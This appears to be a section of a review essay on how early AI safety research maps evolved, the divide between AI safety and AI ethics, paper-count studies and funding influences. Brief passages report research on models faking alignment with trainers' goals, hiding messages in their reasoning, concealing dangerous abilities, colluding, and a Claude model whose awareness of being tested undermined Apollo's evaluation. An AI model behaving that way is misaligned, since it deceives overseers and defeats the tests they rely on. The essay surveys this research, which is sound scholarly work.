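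Changes in technology probably explain most of what disappeared. Safe exploration was an obvious worry when researchers imagined robots learning by trial and error in real offices. Language models do much of their learning from text, so fewer researchers needed the category. The danger remains, though it no longer appears under the heading used in 2016. AI agents can now delete files or send messages, and the Singapore Consensus recommends confining them to sandboxes, closed environments that limit the damage from their mistakes.

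Interpretability grew the most, even though Amodei and colleagues, who called it transparency, had left it out of their 2016 map. The map's authority evidently did not stop people from working on it. Interpretability accounts for 35% of the safety papers in Silva's count. Part of that share comes from the counting rules, which include general research on how models work, even toy models. But seven of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas also concern model transparency, so the growth isn't only an effect of Silva's definition.

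Research on deception has split into smaller categories. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein expected highly intelligent systems to deceive their operators, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues put hidden behaviour under one heading. Open Philanthropy had separate areas for models that pretend to share their trainers' goals, models that hide messages in their written reasoning, and tests of whether a model can conceal dangerous abilities. By then people could observe what had earlier been predicted. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined a Claude 4.6 model, the model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

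One compiler of the first *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* wrote that the field's active agendas had "changed completely" in five years. Large language models, now the field's main object of study, hardly existed when most of the early AI safety maps appeared. By contrast, the four corners of the materials tetrahedron have lasted more than 35 years, with some support from accreditation.

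New categories can also win support from funders well before they produce many conference papers. Control evaluations were starred in Open Philanthropy's list, and the first aim of the Alignment Project is similar, yet Silva found only two papers mainly about control and 14 mainly about scheming and deception. These figures are probably too low, because Silva counted each paper under one main category and left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears. Most of the 2025 grants also came too late to affect that year's conferences. If the new funding calls are influencing what researchers study, the number of papers on control and deception should rise faster than the number on interpretability at the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

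## What the early AI safety maps left out and whether the omissions last

Researchers have dropped or renamed many categories on the early AI safety maps, but the assumptions behind those categories could last longer. Several maps treated safety as the prevention of accidents and described an AI system as an agent with an objective. Most separated technical work from governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that control how people build and use AI. Some also separated AI safety from AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. There were good reasons for these choices, but critics argue that the choices hide important harms.

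### Accidents despite working safeguards

The 2016 map *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated safety as accident prevention, so machine learning researchers could study it with their usual tools. They would have needed evidence from outside the laboratory to study careless or malicious companies.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches three of the map's five problems to real failures. For safe exploration, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, chose self-driving cars that learn on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian while she crossed outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

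AI safety researchers already called this problem "absent supervision". Uber's managers could guard against it by reviewing how operators had behaved, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 also involved a safeguard that people could have used but did not. The car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The system had what researchers call safe interruptibility, meaning that the driver could override it, but the driver had come to rely on the automation and took no action. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers need to study engineering practice and the people around a system as well as its design.

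Three hand-picked cases show that the map misses something, but they can't show how often. The map does cover part of what went wrong in each crash, since better recognition software might have prevented both. But an engineer who relied on the map alone would improve the software without addressing the problems in Uber's management.

The 2016 definition of accidents also leaves out harm that a designer expects and accepts. Raji and Dobbe argue that people who control a system sometimes knowingly set priorities that harm others with less influence. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. Netflix stood to gain from better recommendations, while its subscribers lost privacy.

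The early maps limited AI safety to accidents, but the field has since expanded to cover much of misuse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, and the safety papers include work on cyberattacks, weapons development and AI-assisted coups. Governments had never limited safety to accidents. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed discrimination and bias among the harms that safe systems should avoid.

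Research on organisational failings shows less sign of change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some safety research on deploying systems and monitoring them afterwards, but robustness was the most common subject among the remedies. They also found that safety researchers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to study or design it. These methods are common in AI ethics, and Raji and Dobbe had called for something similar.

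### A machine with a goal

If researchers picture an AI system as an agent, they can write down its objective, compare that objective with what people wanted and measure the difference. The picture has also become more realistic. It did not fit language models well when they mainly answered questions, but companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

One drawback of the 2016 map is that it directs attention to what a system does once it is running, such as a robot knocking over a vase as a side effect of its task. Raji and Dobbe point out that people can suffer harm before a system has done anything. Such harm would occur even if the system's objective were perfectly designed. Developers of facial recognition need millions of images of faces, which they often obtain without respecting privacy. Poorly paid workers label the data, some of it graphic, and training uses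 large amounts of energy.

The picture can also make it harder to ask whether to use machine learning for the task at all. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a cancer treatment adviser built with IBM's Watson. Health privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Then US regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

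The 2016 map would classify this as a scalable oversight problem, to be addressed by finding a better substitute measure. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks do not suit machine learning. They note that Watson did better in genomics, where the data are structured and consistently recorded.

Other critics think the picture of an agent encourages researchers to see intentions that are not there. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the unstated assumptions behind fears of an AI catastrophe and want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into institutions. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI with research on ape language from 50 years ago. They warn that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. But they take the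 risk seriously, and their argument supports doing better experiments rather than abandoning the subject.

The theory of ideal agents, the most abstract version of the picture, has become a small speciality. Researchers increasingly study several agents at once instead, including how they might collude. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety researchers tend to study AI agents that act alone or deal with other AI agents, while ethics researchers usually study how agents affect the people who use them. Some safety papers include people, often by treating them as agents in the model. Such a model can represent a driver who makes mistakes, but perhaps not a company that has stopped checking on its drivers.

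### Technical work without governance

A technical finding can be useful in any country, whatever its laws, which is a good reason to keep technical research separate from governance, especially in a document that needs wide support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus left out AI policy, which probably made it easier for its many contributors to agree. The separation also makes sense because few machine learning researchers are trained in law or politics.

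Not all of the early overviews drew this line. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included law and economics in 2015. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed research on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and gave public policy its own section, though that section took up only about three of the first 20 pages. The overviews that omitted such subjects therefore did so by choice.

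Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published the best-known objection in *Science* in July 2023. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that a sociotechnical approach means studying an AI system's risks in the context of the larger social systems to which it belongs.

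Lazar and Nelson observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They also worried about timing, because the British government had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was setting its priorities.

That taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project brought in more disciplines, as the critics had wanted. But a discipline can join the field without the questions it would normally ask. The project's questions for economists are mainly about the incentives of AI systems, while Lazar and Nelson's complaint about trust and safety teams is about the incentives of the companies that build those systems.

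Philosophers have also questioned whether the field should be defined by its methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies and reduces hazards in engineered systems. They object that this definition would exclude proposals to license AI models by the computing power used in training. It would also exclude philosophical arguments that intelligent systems might seek power, which have been central to the field from the start.

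Much of the literature in both AI safety and AI ethics now discusses governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about a lack of international coordination and common standards. Safety researchers tend to want rules that keep systems reliable, while ethics researchers want to know who is liable when a system does harm. However, the safety sample included papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so it was bound to contain some work on governance. Counting these organisations as part of AI safety is also a sign that the old boundary has weakened.

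People also cross the boundary. Paul Christiano, who drew the 2019 tree of AI alignment, later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. People without technical credentials have found it harder to take part. After a workshop at Stanford, the university's Center for Ethics in Society described community advocacy groups as a notable omission from much work on AI safety.

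### Should safety include ethics?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most systematic case against separating AI safety from AI ethics. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Bias and loss of privacy would then count as safety problems, alongside terrorism and loss of control over AI. They think the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

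Part of their argument is that the two kinds of harm often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Most technical safety research also uses existing models, and its methods do not depend on how large the eventual harm might be. A definition limited to future catastrophes would therefore exclude much of what people already call AI safety.

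The rest of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is practical. They imagine three research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the last uses only engineering methods. They argue that the first would prevent the most harm, because the other two would automatically pass over some good projects. They respond to the worry that the first would neglect catastrophes by saying it would still prioritize work on them wherever that work deserved it.

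This reply assumes that a community can compare such projects fairly. Harm from existing systems is visible and has identifiable victims, while estimates of a future catastrophe depend on disputed forecasts. Researchers may reserve their field's attention for catastrophic risk because they don't trust themselves, or their funders, to weigh the two correctly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that the narrow definition is arbitrary as a description of the research, but not that it would be worse in practice.

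Critics of a broad definition make cruder versions of the same point. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund says that threats to civilisation obviously differ from unrepresentative pictures of car mechanics. That is true, but it does not answer the argument about shared causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a more useful objection, that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training.

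Some people in AI ethics also want to remain separate from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller describe these critics' "distraction argument" that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Others doubt that "safety" is the right word for every concern about AI. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, remarked that even this speech firmly tied policy to "safe AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that their definition leaves out many questions about who holds power and whether they hold it legitimately.

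### What the counts show

Two studies from the same period reach apparently opposite conclusions about what AI safety researchers care about. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions, and finds that effective altruism, concern for the very long-term future and fear of human extinction were foundational to the field.

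In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) set out to test the belief that AI safety is mainly about extreme risks. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from influential work. After reading and filtering, they kept 383 and sorted them by eight types of risk. The most common was noisy or unusual data, and the rarest was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, a category that included existential risk.

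Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology, and that defining it by extinction risk drives away researchers who could help. But their search term "robust" brought in many papers on reliable classification by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as part of an AI safety community. Their review also left out online forums, where much of that community's discussion takes place. Their conclusions and those of Ahmed and colleagues can both be right, because Ahmed and colleagues studied a social group rather than a literature.

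Later studies directly measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to select those on safety or ethics. Silva compared the growth of the two fields.

| Study | Papers | Main result on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 on safety | Everyday reliability far more common than existential risk |
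| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 on safety or ethics, 2020–2025 | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 3,550, about half from each field | Wording becoming more similar |
| Silva | 2,182 on safety, 2020–2025 | Safety has overtaken ethics; no safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities |

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, compared with 68.2% for ethics. These three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups. But 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, so the calculation must have assigned them to a side or left them out. With two groups of this size, about half of all collaborations would stay within a group by chance, so the separation is real, even though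 many of the people involved do not clearly belong to either side.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most research networks have a few very well-connected members, so this is weak evidence of a special problem. In another, more convincing test, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

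Researchers may read and cite work from the other field without co-writing papers with people in it, and Roytburg and Miller did not count citations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison suggests that ideas do pass between the fields. They found that the wording of titles and abstracts in the two literatures was growing more alike, with safety papers moving closer to ethics papers, though they caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. They also read the abstracts and found common interests in explaining AI decisions, improving benchmarks and learning what people value.

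Even on these shared subjects, researchers often want different things. In AI ethics, an explanation of a system's decision helps people challenge the decision or hold the system's owner accountable after a failure, whereas AI safety researchers usually aim to prevent the failure.

The starkest result is Silva's finding that the papers did not mention Black communities. The study drew on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person as if he were the whole of humanity. By that argument, research on risks to "humanity" may overlook people whom AI harms unequally. Silva had stated in advance what findings would contradict the argument. If the check covered only titles and abstracts, as the sorting of papers did, some papers may discuss these communities in the main text. Even so, their complete absence from so many papers is hard to attribute to chance.

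The balance between the fields is also changing quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a separate count of accepted papers at three machine learning conferences, found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. If the field's boundaries don't change, they will affect many more researchers than they did in 2016.

Efforts to connect the fields are under way. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes subjects that would extend safety research to the interaction between people and AI, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is still unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes both safety and ethics in its name, but Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks.

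Critics have also joined official surveys. Raji and Nelson helped write the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. Dobbe replied to that report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), and Bengio and colleagues list him among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition.

### Maps, money and early recruits

The division between safety and ethics probably predates the maps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put fairness and privacy outside its subject in 2016, but fairness researchers were already holding their own workshop that year, and Ahmed and colleagues trace the community concerned with existential risk to the early 2000s. The paper may still have made the division look more natural to newcomers.

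Funding is a strong rival explanation for why it lasted. Donors who fear a catastrophe would favour research on catastrophic risk whatever the early maps looked like. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation strengthened the community in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

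Companies influence the field through access to models and through publication. Many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the newest models. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people would take on. Such reviews would discourage research on a company's own failings far more than a definition in a 2016 paper would. Company research also reaches a large share of the field's readers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google among the largest producers of AI safety articles, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that AI research funded by large technology companies is more cited and more insular.

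Interpretability offers the best chance to separate these influences, because it grew even though the 2016 map left it out. Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 map, has called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who helped write the 2016 map, are among Anthropic's founders. They evidently did not limit themselves to what their map covered, and their later decisions as employers probably mattered more than the map did. Google DeepMind has since scaled back some of its own work in this branch.

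The skills of the first recruits may best explain the lack of participatory methods. Few people with a doctorate in machine learning have learned to run interviews or public consultations, though no early map ruled these methods out. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), a study of AI research in general, found that only 8% of papers written solely by computer scientists centred on a societal question. Teams that included social scientists or humanists gave these questions the most attention, but researchers who already care about societal questions may be more likely to seek out those colleagues.

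Social ties make the original mix of skills hard to change. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Anthropology disappeared from cognitive science courses even though it was one corner of the hexagon, so adding a discipline to an AI safety map would probably not be enough to bring in its researchers.

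The early maps have had a clearer effect on how people measure the field. Roytburg and Miller took their 114 safety keywords from surveys that build on the five problems in the 2016 map. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review followed references from 11 papers, including the 2015 and 2016 maps, and adapted its types of risk from a DeepMind scheme. Studies like these can find a boundary partly because they started with categories that assume one. For example, a paper on why hospital staff ignore a diagnostic program's warnings might match none of the safety keywords and so not be counted as AI safety.
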